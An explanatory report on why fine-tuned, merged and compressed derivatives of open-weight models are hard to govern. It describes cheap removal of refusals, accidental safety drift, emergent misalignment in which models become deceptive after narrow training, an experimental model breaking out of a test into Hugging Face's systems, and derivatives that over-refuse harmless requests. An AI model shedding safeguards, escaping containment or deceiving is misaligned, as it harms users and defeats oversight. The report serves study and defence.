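# Why many independently fine-tuned AI models with different ethical settings are hard to govern

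## How one released model becomes thousands with different standards

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and others have released models this way since 2023. Many people then retrain these models to add a language, fit a product, write better fiction or stop the model refusing requests. Each retrained version, called a derivative, can have its own standards of conduct. Derivatives are hard to govern even if none is especially dangerous. Laws, tests and licences mostly apply to a named model with a known maker, while derivatives come from thousands of makers who share no common rules and often know little about the model they started from.

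### Weights, and the ways people change them

A language model produces text by passing its input through a long series of multiplications with stored numbers called weights. A mid-sized model has tens of billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next word of a text, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In *Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" to "open source" because developers usually keep back the training data and much of the code. The missing parts matter less for governance than one might expect, because anyone who has the weights can already run and retrain the model.

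Late in training, the developer shows the model requests it should decline and good answers to requests it should accept, and rewards desired behavior. This safety training changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge of French and chemistry. There is no separate refusal component that the developer could lock before releasing the model.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change what the model does. In its full form it adjusts every weight and needs expensive hardware. Many small makers train an adapter instead, a little file of corrections that sits on top of the original. In the commonest design the original table of weights W stays as it is, and the maker trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product gives the correction:

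new weights = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. People can post the correction as a file, swap it for another, or merge it permanently into the model.

Merging requires no training. The maker combines the weights of two or more models, usually derivatives of the same original. The simplest method is to take a weighted average of the numbers in each position. This works because weights in the same position still have roughly the same function in models with a common ancestor. Finally, compression stores each weight less precisely. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and about 13.5 at 4 bits, which fits in the memory of a good laptop.

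### One request, three answers

Ethical settings are the standards of conduct a model has been trained to follow. They cover what it refuses, how it treats contested questions, and whose instructions come first. Suppose someone asks, "How many paracetamol tablets would be dangerous for an adult?" A derivative from a hospital supplier gives the toxic dose by body weight and then describes treatment. A derivative from a company that tutors schoolchildren gives no figure, asks whether anyone has taken tablets, and supplies an emergency number. A safeguard-stripped model, which someone has deliberately altered so that it seldom refuses, gives a number of tablets and no other information.

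The first two answers suit the users their makers had in mind, but each would be a mistake if the models were swapped. Even the third would be acceptable for a pharmacist. A nurse, a frightened parent or a person in despair could type the same request, so a regulator cannot judge the answers without knowing where each model is used. Much of the variation among derivatives is harmless or useful in this way, which is one reason it is hard to write a single standard for all of them.

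### Down the line from Alibaba to a laptop

In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a model roughly the size of the one in the example above. At that point, Alibaba had decided everything about how the model behaved, from what it refused to how it discussed Chinese politics. The rest of this lineage, the chain from an original model to a given derivative, is a made-up but typical example.

A Brazilian health-software company fine-tunes the model on clinic conversations in Portuguese so that it will talk frankly about doses. By choosing the examples, the company decides how the model behaves on the subjects they cover. It has made no decisions about elections, weapons or sex, so the model inherits Alibaba's standards on those subjects, though the new training may have changed them. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards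 while fine-tuning it, and standard tests did not flag the change.

The company publishes its version. A hobbyist who likes its bedside manner merges it, sixty parts to forty, with a role-play derivative of the same Qwen model, chats with the result for an evening and uploads it. Nobody writes down what the merged model should refuse, so its ethical settings are whatever the merge happens to produce. A third person, who cares about file size and speed, then compresses it for laptops. That person probably has no view on the model's conduct, although rounding billions of weights can shift it a little. The laptop's owner adds standing instructions and perhaps gives the model access to files. The model is now three generations from Alibaba's original, and the health company was the last to choose its ethical settings deliberately, for an unrelated use.

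In early December 2026, the *Models* page of Hugging Face, the largest hosting site for model files, listed DeepSeek's own DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 among its trending models, with 117,000 downloads. The same page showed a compressed copy from a different account with 1.38 million downloads. Two more copies, from two other accounts, were labelled "abliterated" and "UNCENSORED", which usually means the maker has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Someone looking for the DeepSeek model would therefore find at least four versions from four sources.

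*Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, describes open weights as dividing control among several parties. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. The hosting site controls what it displays about a model's origin and which files it checks or restricts. Whoever builds a product controls what data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval. The essay would give each party duties according to what it controls. This is sensible for a supply chain of companies, but it fits the hobbyist less well, because she has complete control over the merged model's behavior without really knowing how it behaves.

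### How many, and from where

Hugging Face counted 3,192,960 public models in early December 2026, including image, speech and classification models as well as language models. The total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or about 2,500 new models a day, according to the site's own summer report, as summarised by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Most models are rarely used: 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. An overseer who watched only that most-downloaded 1.5% would still have some 44,000 models to track. Download counts are also the wrong measure for some harms, because one competent person with an obscure model may be enough to cause them.

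The best evidence on how people derive models from one another is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which uses Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Trained annotators labeled 2,875 of the most downloaded models by hand, covering about half of all downloads. In that sample, models made by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example inputs and the desired outputs, accounted for 21% of downloads. Those made by continued pretraining, which is further training on bulk text, accounted for 16%, and compressed models for 4%. Models that had been through two or more derivations accounted for 7%.

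These shares probably understate today's. The sample covers only each week's 200 most popular models, where large companies' originals do best, and it averages over years in which few people compressed models. By 2025, compressed models had 12.2% of downloads, up from 3.8% the year before, and models using adapters and similar light methods had 8.8%. Merges had 1.3%, down from 3.8% in 2023. The compressed copy in the example is therefore much more typical than the hobbyist's merge.

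The open models that developers adapt most often have shifted from European to American to Chinese in under three years. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and the derivatives whose makers named one of them as a parent. European models, in practice those of the French company Mistral, accounted for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% by February 2026. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. Chinese models reached 70% by February 2026, with Alibaba's Qwen family alone at 69%. The count excludes copies repackaged for local use and anything with five downloads or fewer, so it measures adaptation rather than copying.

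Chinese models are now the base for large American ones too. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese originals. A typical derivative therefore starts with ethical defaults that now come mainly from one company in Hangzhou, and it keeps them unless its maker thinks to change them.

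Counts of Qwen derivatives vary by source. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), gave Hugging Face's count as more than 170,000 on 1 December. Alibaba had already claimed over 300,000 in August, in a press statement carried by Fortune (2026). Models on other hosting sites, and models whose makers never declare what they built on, may explain part of the difference. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, put growth at 180 to 210 new derivatives every day.

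### Who makes derivatives, and why

Companies no longer dominate the making of open models. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%. Intermediaries that specialize in repackaging other people's models have also emerged. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. These groups seldom set out to change how a model behaves, but many users get their copies from them.

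Some makers do want their models to behave differently, and language is an old and uncontroversial reason. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Other makers adapt models for medicine. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL made Meditron by training Meta's Llama 2 further on medical papers and guidelines. A clinical model has to discuss overdoses, sexual health and dying frankly, and a general-purpose model's caution interferes with that.

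Security researchers also object to models that refuse to handle exploits, since a refusal protects nobody when the person asking is the victim. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hugging Face first used commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge doctoral student, told Hall that some AI companies give special access to researchers who work on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

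Role-play accounts for a lot of hobbyist work. Writers and players want villains who stay villainous, and erotic or violent scenes without moral commentary. Some makers also have political motives. They may retrain a model to correct what they think is a left or right bias, or to introduce one, and they differ on what counts as neutral. The developer Eric Hartford, who made some of the best-known early "uncensored" models, argued in 2023 that American popular culture is not the only culture and that rival political camps should each have their own model.

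In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove Chinese state censorship. It answers questions that the original avoided or met with the government's official line, such as those about the Tiananmen Square killings. Few people outside China would call that misuse, but someone who wanted help with a phishing campaign or a weapon could use the same method, training a model on the questions it declines until it answers them. And if a novelist removes a model's refusals and uploads it for other novelists, everyone else can use it too. A rule against removing refusals would therefore restrict Perplexity, security analysts and novelists as well as the people it was meant to stop.

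### What the owner of a hosted model can still do

A hosted model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude models, stays on computers that its owner controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The owner can monitor use, filter requests and answers, ban an account, fix a weakness for every user at once, or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights permanently ends these controls. The main safeguard left is refusal training, which people with the weights can often reverse easily. Hedlin (2026) likewise writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a developer has no "kill switch" for copies already on other people's machines. Hedlin nonetheless wants the United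 States to release more open-weight models, with safeguards that are harder to remove, rather than leave their development to China.

Some organisations choose open weights because the developer loses control of the model. AISI also notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, send no data back to the developer, adapt the model to a task, and rely on a base that nobody else can alter or retire. A hospital that has spent a year validating a model does not want its supplier to change the model's behaviour overnight, so it has reason to choose open weights for the same permanence that troubles regulators.

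### A shorter head start

Loose control over the derivatives of open-weight models did little harm when those models were far weaker than the best closed ones, but the gap has shrunk. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, performed about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. The upper figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. One long attack run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2,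 compared with roughly $85 with either Opus model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $1.19 but didn't get as far.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and the estimate covers only hacking. The estimate also does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. An early answer came within weeks, from a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi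 K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on about half.

The newest closed models kept a real lead, but Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released models, all of them closed, had done before. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive work, so the testers did not have to remove them first. Anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses such a model starts with most of that ability already in the weights, whatever ethical settings they choose.

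## How fine-tuning changes a model's conduct, on purpose and by accident

Some developers fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, and others to give it different values, such as the norms of another country. Many only want to teach it a skill, and its conduct changes as a side effect. An outsider often cannot tell which of these has happened, because any of them could lead a derivative to answer a question that the original model declined. The difference matters for governing derivatives because a company whose model changed by accident will usually want to hear about it and fix it, unlike someone who removed the refusals deliberately.

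### Removing refusals on purpose

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply, usually with little loss of ability. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that in 2024 stripped most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post, puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, the successor to Zhipu's GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3's safeguards were already weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

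Sokhansanj, an engineer at Drexel University, wanted to know how many models with their safeguards removed people had published and how those models behave. In September 2025, a program searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "roleplay". It found 8,608 repositories, the folders in which the site stores models, from 1,303 accounts. Together they had 43 million recorded downloads, slightly more than one popular Qwen model alone.

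Sokhansanj then gave 50 requests to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. The requests ranged from a phishing script aimed at elderly people to a fake news story about the European Parliament. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the answers, and on a sample of 300, it and Sokhansanj agreed 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. On average, the unmodified models complied, fully or in part, with 19.2% of the requests, and the modified ones with 80.0%. For direct requests for harmful instructions, such as the phishing script, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

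Model size made little difference to compliance. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion, so a rule that covered only large models would miss many of the most compliant ones. The most compliant model was a merge, and it refused less often than one of the models it combined, so a hobbyist who merges two models can't assume that the result's behavior will fall between theirs.

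Five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads, and twenty received 85.8%. Most of these accounts seem to belong to individuals or small groups, some of whom convert and repost other people's models in bulk. A hosting site that wanted to act could start with these few accounts, although anyone who already has a copy of a model can upload it again.

The study has several weaknesses. It tested only twenty of 8,608 models, and its selection rule favoured the larger and newer models in each family. The five unmodified models did not include the originals of most of the twenty, so the study mainly compares two groups rather than the same models before and after modification. One of the five, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests. The keyword search also missed makers who don't advertise what they have done, and it included role-play models whose makers may have had no interest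 in safeguards. These weaknesses could not plausibly account for a gap of 61 percentage points, but they do mean that 80% is not a reliable estimate of the rate for uncensored models in general.

### Changing values on purpose

Some of the 50 requests count as harmful only in certain countries. Sokhansanj based a group of them on Chinese regulations, so a model's rate of unsafe compliance rises if it writes a poem praising Tibetan independence or suggests how factory workers in Shenzhen might organise an unsanctioned strike. Perplexity's R1 1776, a DeepSeek model with the Chinese censorship trained out, would probably look less safe than the original on a test like this. That change would count as a lost safeguard or a corrected bias, depending on whose standard the tester adopts.

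Even makers who advertise "uncensored" models seem to be selective about which refusals they remove. Compliance rose least for requests for biased or stereotyped content, such as a case against women as leaders in technology. Sokhansanj suspects that the people who assemble the training examples care more about removing other refusals. If so, these models still have a set of values, which their makers chose partly by leaving some subjects out of the training examples.

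Modified models may also keep traces of where their originals came from. Modified versions of Western models complied more often with requests that break Chinese rules than with requests that break European ones. Modified DeepSeek models did the opposite, complying with 80% of the requests that break European rules and 74% of those that break Chinese rules, while modified Qwen models showed no such difference. Each of these comparisons rests on very few models, because the 20 models are spread over half a dozen families.

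Sokhansanj suggests that developers could reduce the demand for uncensored models by making it easier to adapt a model to the values of a community or a single user. A novelist who wants a convincing villain might then have no reason to download a model that will also write phishing scripts. People who want phishing scripts would still have a reason to download one. Developers would also need a way to check that only the intended values have changed. Most studies of derivative models count refusals, which are far easier to score than a slant on a contested question, so there is much less evidence about shifts in the opinions models express than about lost safeguards.

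### Drift after ordinary fine-tuning

Training a model on entirely harmless examples usually makes it refuse less. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, using SafeTune, their toolkit for measuring and repairing such changes. They trained four small models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on mathematics, code and general instructions, and also trained the two Llama models on medicine and law. Each model went through the data once, using an adapter. Of the 16 derivatives, 15 refused fewer harmful requests than their originals.

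Models' refusal rates for harmful requests fell by widely varying amounts. Training on mathematics lowered the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on code cut the smaller Llama model's rate from 78% to 14%, but lowered that of Alibaba's model by only 0.3 points. A maker therefore can't predict the drift from the subject of the training data, or from experience with a different model.

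Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, probably because the training data consists of requests followed by helpful answers. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested medical models among others, proposes that training on clinical questions rewards a model for complying, which weakens refusals it learned earlier. Some researchers add that refusal depends on a small part of the structure in a model's weights, which broad training easily overwrites. Seth and colleagues note that others dispute this because they found no clean separation between the changes that affect safety and those that affect ability.

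The clinical case is directly relevant to the Brazilian health company in the earlier example. Seth and colleagues trained a Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about making illegal substances. Its score on medical exam questions hardly changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a company that tested only medical knowledge would not have noticed the problem.

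Medical training can make a model less safe, but it doesn't always. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found a medically trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B worse than the original on all six safety measures, including how it handled contradictory information and whether it treated demographic groups alike. In the robot study, however, UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. That study concludes that a maker can preserve safety during medical training but has to design for it.

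Drift can also be specific to the job a model is trained for. In another SafeTune case, Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusals of generally harmful requests fell by only four percentage points. On prompts that pushed it to lend unfairly, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and answers that justified a decision by a protected characteristic such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. All the reported percentages are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests a test of about 24 prompts. The lost refusals may therefore amount to two answers, so the increase in discriminatory reasoning is better evidence of drift.

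### What an audit of public derivatives found

One team built the SafeTune models in a laboratory, where it controlled the data and the training. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead studied derivatives that other people had posted on Hugging Face. They used 15 public sets of test questions to compare eight derivatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and four of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B with the developers' own safety-trained versions. Each model received separate scores out of 100 for declining harmful requests, withholding help with hacking, accepting harmless requests, and general ability.

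On average the Llama derivatives scored 4.9 points lower on harmful requests than Meta's version, which itself scored only 55.8. The Qwen derivatives showed no average loss and in fact scored 0.7 points higher. Individual models moved much further in both directions, as a selection shows:

| Derivative | Declining harmful requests | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
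| Llama: raw model, no safety training | −17.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Llama: Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Llama: code-instruct (programming) | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Llama: Abliterated (refusals removed on purpose) | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Llama: Vikhr-Instruct (Russian) | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Qwen: Sushi-Coder (programming) | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen: hh_harmful (trained on harmful data) | −2.7 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
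| Qwen: Qwen3-1.7B-FC (calls other software) | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

*Change from the developer's safety-trained version, in points. A minus sign means the derivative did worse.*

The Llama average overstates the drift. The largest loss is for Meta's base model, which predates the safety training and so had no safeguards to lose. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The maker of one of the remaining seven models deliberately removed its refusals, so the lower figure still combines deliberate and accidental changes.

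A developer's purpose in fine-tuning a model was a poor predictor of how many points the model lost. The model with its refusals removed lost 1.9 points, and a programming model lost more. Sokhansanj found a far larger effect from deliberately removing refusals, perhaps because the small original model here already complied with over 40% of harmful requests. Among the Qwen derivatives, one trained on harmful data lost 2.7 points and one trained to write programs lost 13.5.

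A model that refuses more harmful requests has not always improved either. The Qwen derivative that calls other software declined many more harmful requests than the original model, but it also declined far more harmless ones. All four Qwen derivatives had this problem, losing an average of 20.1 points on harmless requests. General ability fell by more than nine points on average in both groups. A less capable model will sometimes fail to give harmful help only because it has become worse at giving any help.

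Han and Takahashi ran more limited tests on larger models, with four derivatives of each. Derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 1.4 points better than the original on harmful requests but 8.4 points worse on hacking. Derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen scored 2.3 points worse than the original on harmful requests and about the same on hacking. Larger models may drift less, but four derivatives of each are too few to show this.

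The audit doesn't show how common drift is, because Han and Takahashi picked a handful of well-documented models from about 2,700 derivatives and deliberately included some unsafe ones. Makers who document their work well are probably also more careful than average. The scores are rough, since the three AI models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22% of them. The audit's firmest result is the wide spread among derivatives of a single original, which is consistent with the SafeTune experiments.

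### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In these cases the models mostly became less likely to refuse requests, including ones they should have declined. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, by accident according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They fine-tuned models to put security holes in code when the request hadn't asked for any. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

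In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly across many subjects. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues saw this effect in models trained on insecure code, but not in models trained on secure code or on insecure code that came with an innocent educational reason. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that the code itself can't be the cause, since it is nearly identical in the educational version. The two sets of insecure examples differ in what they imply about the intentions behind the code.

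Later teams have reproduced the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists replications across model families, model sizes and fine-tuning methods, including fine-tuning with the smallest possible adapter, which would hold only about 8,000 numbers for the weight table in the earlier example.

One explanation is that models have already learned something like a bad character from how malicious people talk in human text, and that fine-tuning on narrow bad examples brings it out. The persona study tested this on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data all pushed the activations in the same few directions, which existed in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly bad answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised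 the rate to as much as 45.4%.

Other results fit this account. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked models' internal components by their involvement in the bad behaviour, and three of the top five were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is broad but uneven, and that they could predict from a model's activations before the narrow training which questions it would later answer badly. They also varied the training schedule to try to teach the narrow lesson without the broad effect, but had no convincing success.

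Researchers still don't agree on what causes emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* criticizes most accounts for relying on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It considers a simpler possibility, that the original model already represents the training examples and the supposedly unrelated questions as similar. If so, the spread from one to the other would be less mysterious than it looks to a human reader. The reported rates of misalignment are also uncertain, because they vary with the choice of judge and may partly reflect a general loss of ability.

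The practical danger for makers of derivative models is bad data, whether or not anyone intends harm. If the health company's clinic transcripts contained many harmful answers, the model might also give harmful answers outside medicine. Spreading the bad data over several subjects may not reduce the problem, since in the persona study the same amount did more harm when it was spread that way. Most fine-tuning data isn't harmful in this way, though, and ordinary loss of refusals is probably much more common.

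### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original

Developers have tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning by keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data, which leaves less for anyone who later modifies the model to uncover. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that filtered out text relevant to biological weapons. The resulting models contained much less knowledge of the subject, and some withstood thousands of steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of later fine-tuning aimed at restoring it. In one of the experiments, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

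Filtering training data has not always worked. One attempt with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, had no useful effect, and developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to be sure why some work. A model that has never learned about biological threats can still answer questions about them if the user supplies a textbook or a scientific paper. Filtering may also be poorly suited to preventing hacking, because defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge.

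Filtering training data has a more basic limit for ethical settings. Casper and colleagues find that it works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and that it does not durably change simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. A developer can leave out much of virology, but has no comparable body of text to leave out that would keep a model treating political questions even-handedly or putting a patient's interests first. Filtering can therefore limit what all of a model's derivatives can do, but their makers can still change how they behave.

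### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect the behaviour itself, for instance by simulating attacks during training and rewarding the model for keeping its safeguards afterwards. Its inventors often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but other researchers attack the same models more successfully. Casper and colleagues report that the best result in such outside tests was resistance to several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Ordinary safety training fails within dozens of steps.

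Resisting several hundred steps of fine-tuning is an improvement, but still weak protection. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and the methods that resist longest tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. Most tests have also used only fine-tuning, although merging and compression can weaken safeguards too. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them burdensome.

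Defenses against accidental drift have had mixed results. Seth and colleagues tested several methods that build protection into fine-tuning. One of the better ones kept a Llama model's refusal rate at 94% after training on legal material, compared with 52% without protection. Seven others, including a well-known tamper-resistant method called TAR, did little better than no protection when the team applied them to new model families. These methods also require the maker's cooperation, because they replace the normal training procedure and can't protect a finished model.

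### Repairing a derivative afterwards

A finished derivative can still be patched with a set of corrections to its weights. Han and Takahashi compute their patch once from the safety-trained original, then apply it to any derivative of that model without further training. For the small models, the computation takes a minute or two on one older graphics processor. On the Llama derivatives, the patch raised the average score on harmful requests by 8.5 points, to above the score of Meta's own version. Averaged over all four scores, it recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points that the derivatives had lost.

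Despite those averages, three of the eight Llama derivatives came out worse overall, including the Russian one that had already been safer than its original. On the 27-billion-weight Qwen models, the patch gained 5.6 points on harmful requests but lost 7.6 on harmless ones, leaving the overall score slightly lower. An older method, SafetyLock, did more damage on the small Llama models, lowering their score on harmless requests by 13.8 points. Patches like these tend to make a model more cautious in general, but don't reliably restore the original's judgement about when caution is appropriate.

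Seth and colleagues had larger successes, with the same kind of side effect. The small Llama model originally refused 78% of harmful requests, but only 14% after training on code. A quick patch raised the rate to 68%. A slower method, which trains the model further against harmful answers, raised it to 99%, making the model stricter than the original. Another repair method left a different model unable to solve any of the school math problems in a standard test.

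Patching their clinical model took careful adjustment. The best patch raised its refusals from 57.5% to 72.0% in about four seconds without hurting its medical score, but the original model had refused 87.0%. In a separate run, a different patch at full strength cut refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%. The maker would have to test both refusals and medical accuracy, and a small company might reasonably test only accuracy. In the lending case, two repairs together brought refusals of unfair requests back to 8.3%, but 83% of answers still contained discriminatory reasoning, compared with 67% before any fine-tuning.

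Emergent misalignment may be harder to repair. In the persona study, blocking the harmful directions during training prevented the misalignment, but editing the weights afterwards did not remove it. Someone who downloads a model that is already misaligned therefore can't use the method that worked.

Patches are most useful to someone like the health company, which wants a safe model and has the resources to check the result. They don't stop a maker who wants the refusals gone, who can decline to apply the patch or remove it. Han and Takahashi warn that others could misuse the research behind their patch to weaken refusals, and they want to release the files in stages. Even a willing user has to know which original model a derivative came from, because each family of models needs its own patch.

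## Why testing the original model says little about its derivatives

Developers often publish safety test results when they release an open-weight model. Someone who downloads a derivative may find no other results and has to decide how well the original's results apply to it. Those results come from tests of the original's weights, and most derivatives have different weights.

### From the original's score to the derivative's

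Suppose a developer tests its model, A, and a clinic wants to use a derivative, A1. The clinic might reason as follows:

1. A refused nearly all the harmful requests in the developer's test.
2. Those requests resemble the ones real users make, so A would refuse nearly all harmful requests in use.
3. A1 behaves like A.
4. So A1 would refuse nearly all harmful requests in use.

Testers can't be sure that test requests resemble real ones for any model, including closed ones. Applying the original model's test results to a derivative also requires assuming that the two behave alike. That assumption is safe for an exact copy, which performs the same calculations. But fine-tuning and merging change the weights that produce refusals along with the rest, and even harmless training data can make a model refuse much less.

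Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the evaluation of an original model, A, does not transfer to its derivatives, A1, A2 and so on. Testers examined only A, and nothing ensures that anyone tests the derivatives before people use them. They add that the gap between the tested model and the ones in use widens with each generation. They conclude that anyone judging the safety of an open-weight release has to consider both the original and its derivatives, and that developers shouldn't publish the weights of the most capable models.

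The evidence they cite comes mostly from experiments in which researchers deliberately removed safety training, often for a few hundred dollars. It shows that A1 can behave very differently from A, but not that it usually does, or that the difference grows steadily with each generation of derivatives. Some of the derivatives that Han and Takahashi audited refused harmful requests more often than their originals did. So A1 may be safer than A, but the clinic can't tell from A's score whether it is.

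Failing a safety test is better evidence about a model's derivatives than passing one. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites work on adversarial prompts, which attackers write to get past a model's safeguards. Prompts optimised against an original model worked better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts optimised against unrelated models. If testers find a way past A's safeguards, the clinic has reason to try it on A1. If they find none, the clinic learns much less about A1, because fine-tuning may have created a new weakness.

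A developer can learn more about future derivatives by modifying its own model before release and testing the results. Toh and Jain would give a model the broadest access only if its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. Such a test indicates how much a determined person could change the model, but the developer can't use it to predict how fine-tuning on one company's clinic transcripts will change the model.

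### Copies that change very little

Test results for an original model A are most likely to hold for a derivative A1 when A1 is only a lightly compressed copy. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with copies that stored each weight in 8 or 4 bits. In one test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. The 8-bit copies usually worded their answers differently from the originals, and an AI judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes went in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful answers moved by only about one percentage point, which is within chance. An 8-bit copy could therefore have the same overall score as the original without giving the same answer to a particular prompt.

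The 4-bit copies were less predictable. One Llama model complied with 45.0% of a set of adversarial prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A Qwen model became less safe at 4 bits, with its share of harmful answers rising from 18.0% to 24.2% when Kaya wrote the start of its replies. The third model showed no clear change.

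Kaya then randomly altered the Llama and Qwen models' weights by the same amount as the 4-bit rounding had. These random changes had almost no effect on average, so the shifts came from the particular rounding errors. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model. A buyer who knows only that a copy is "4-bit" therefore can't tell whether its refusals have changed.

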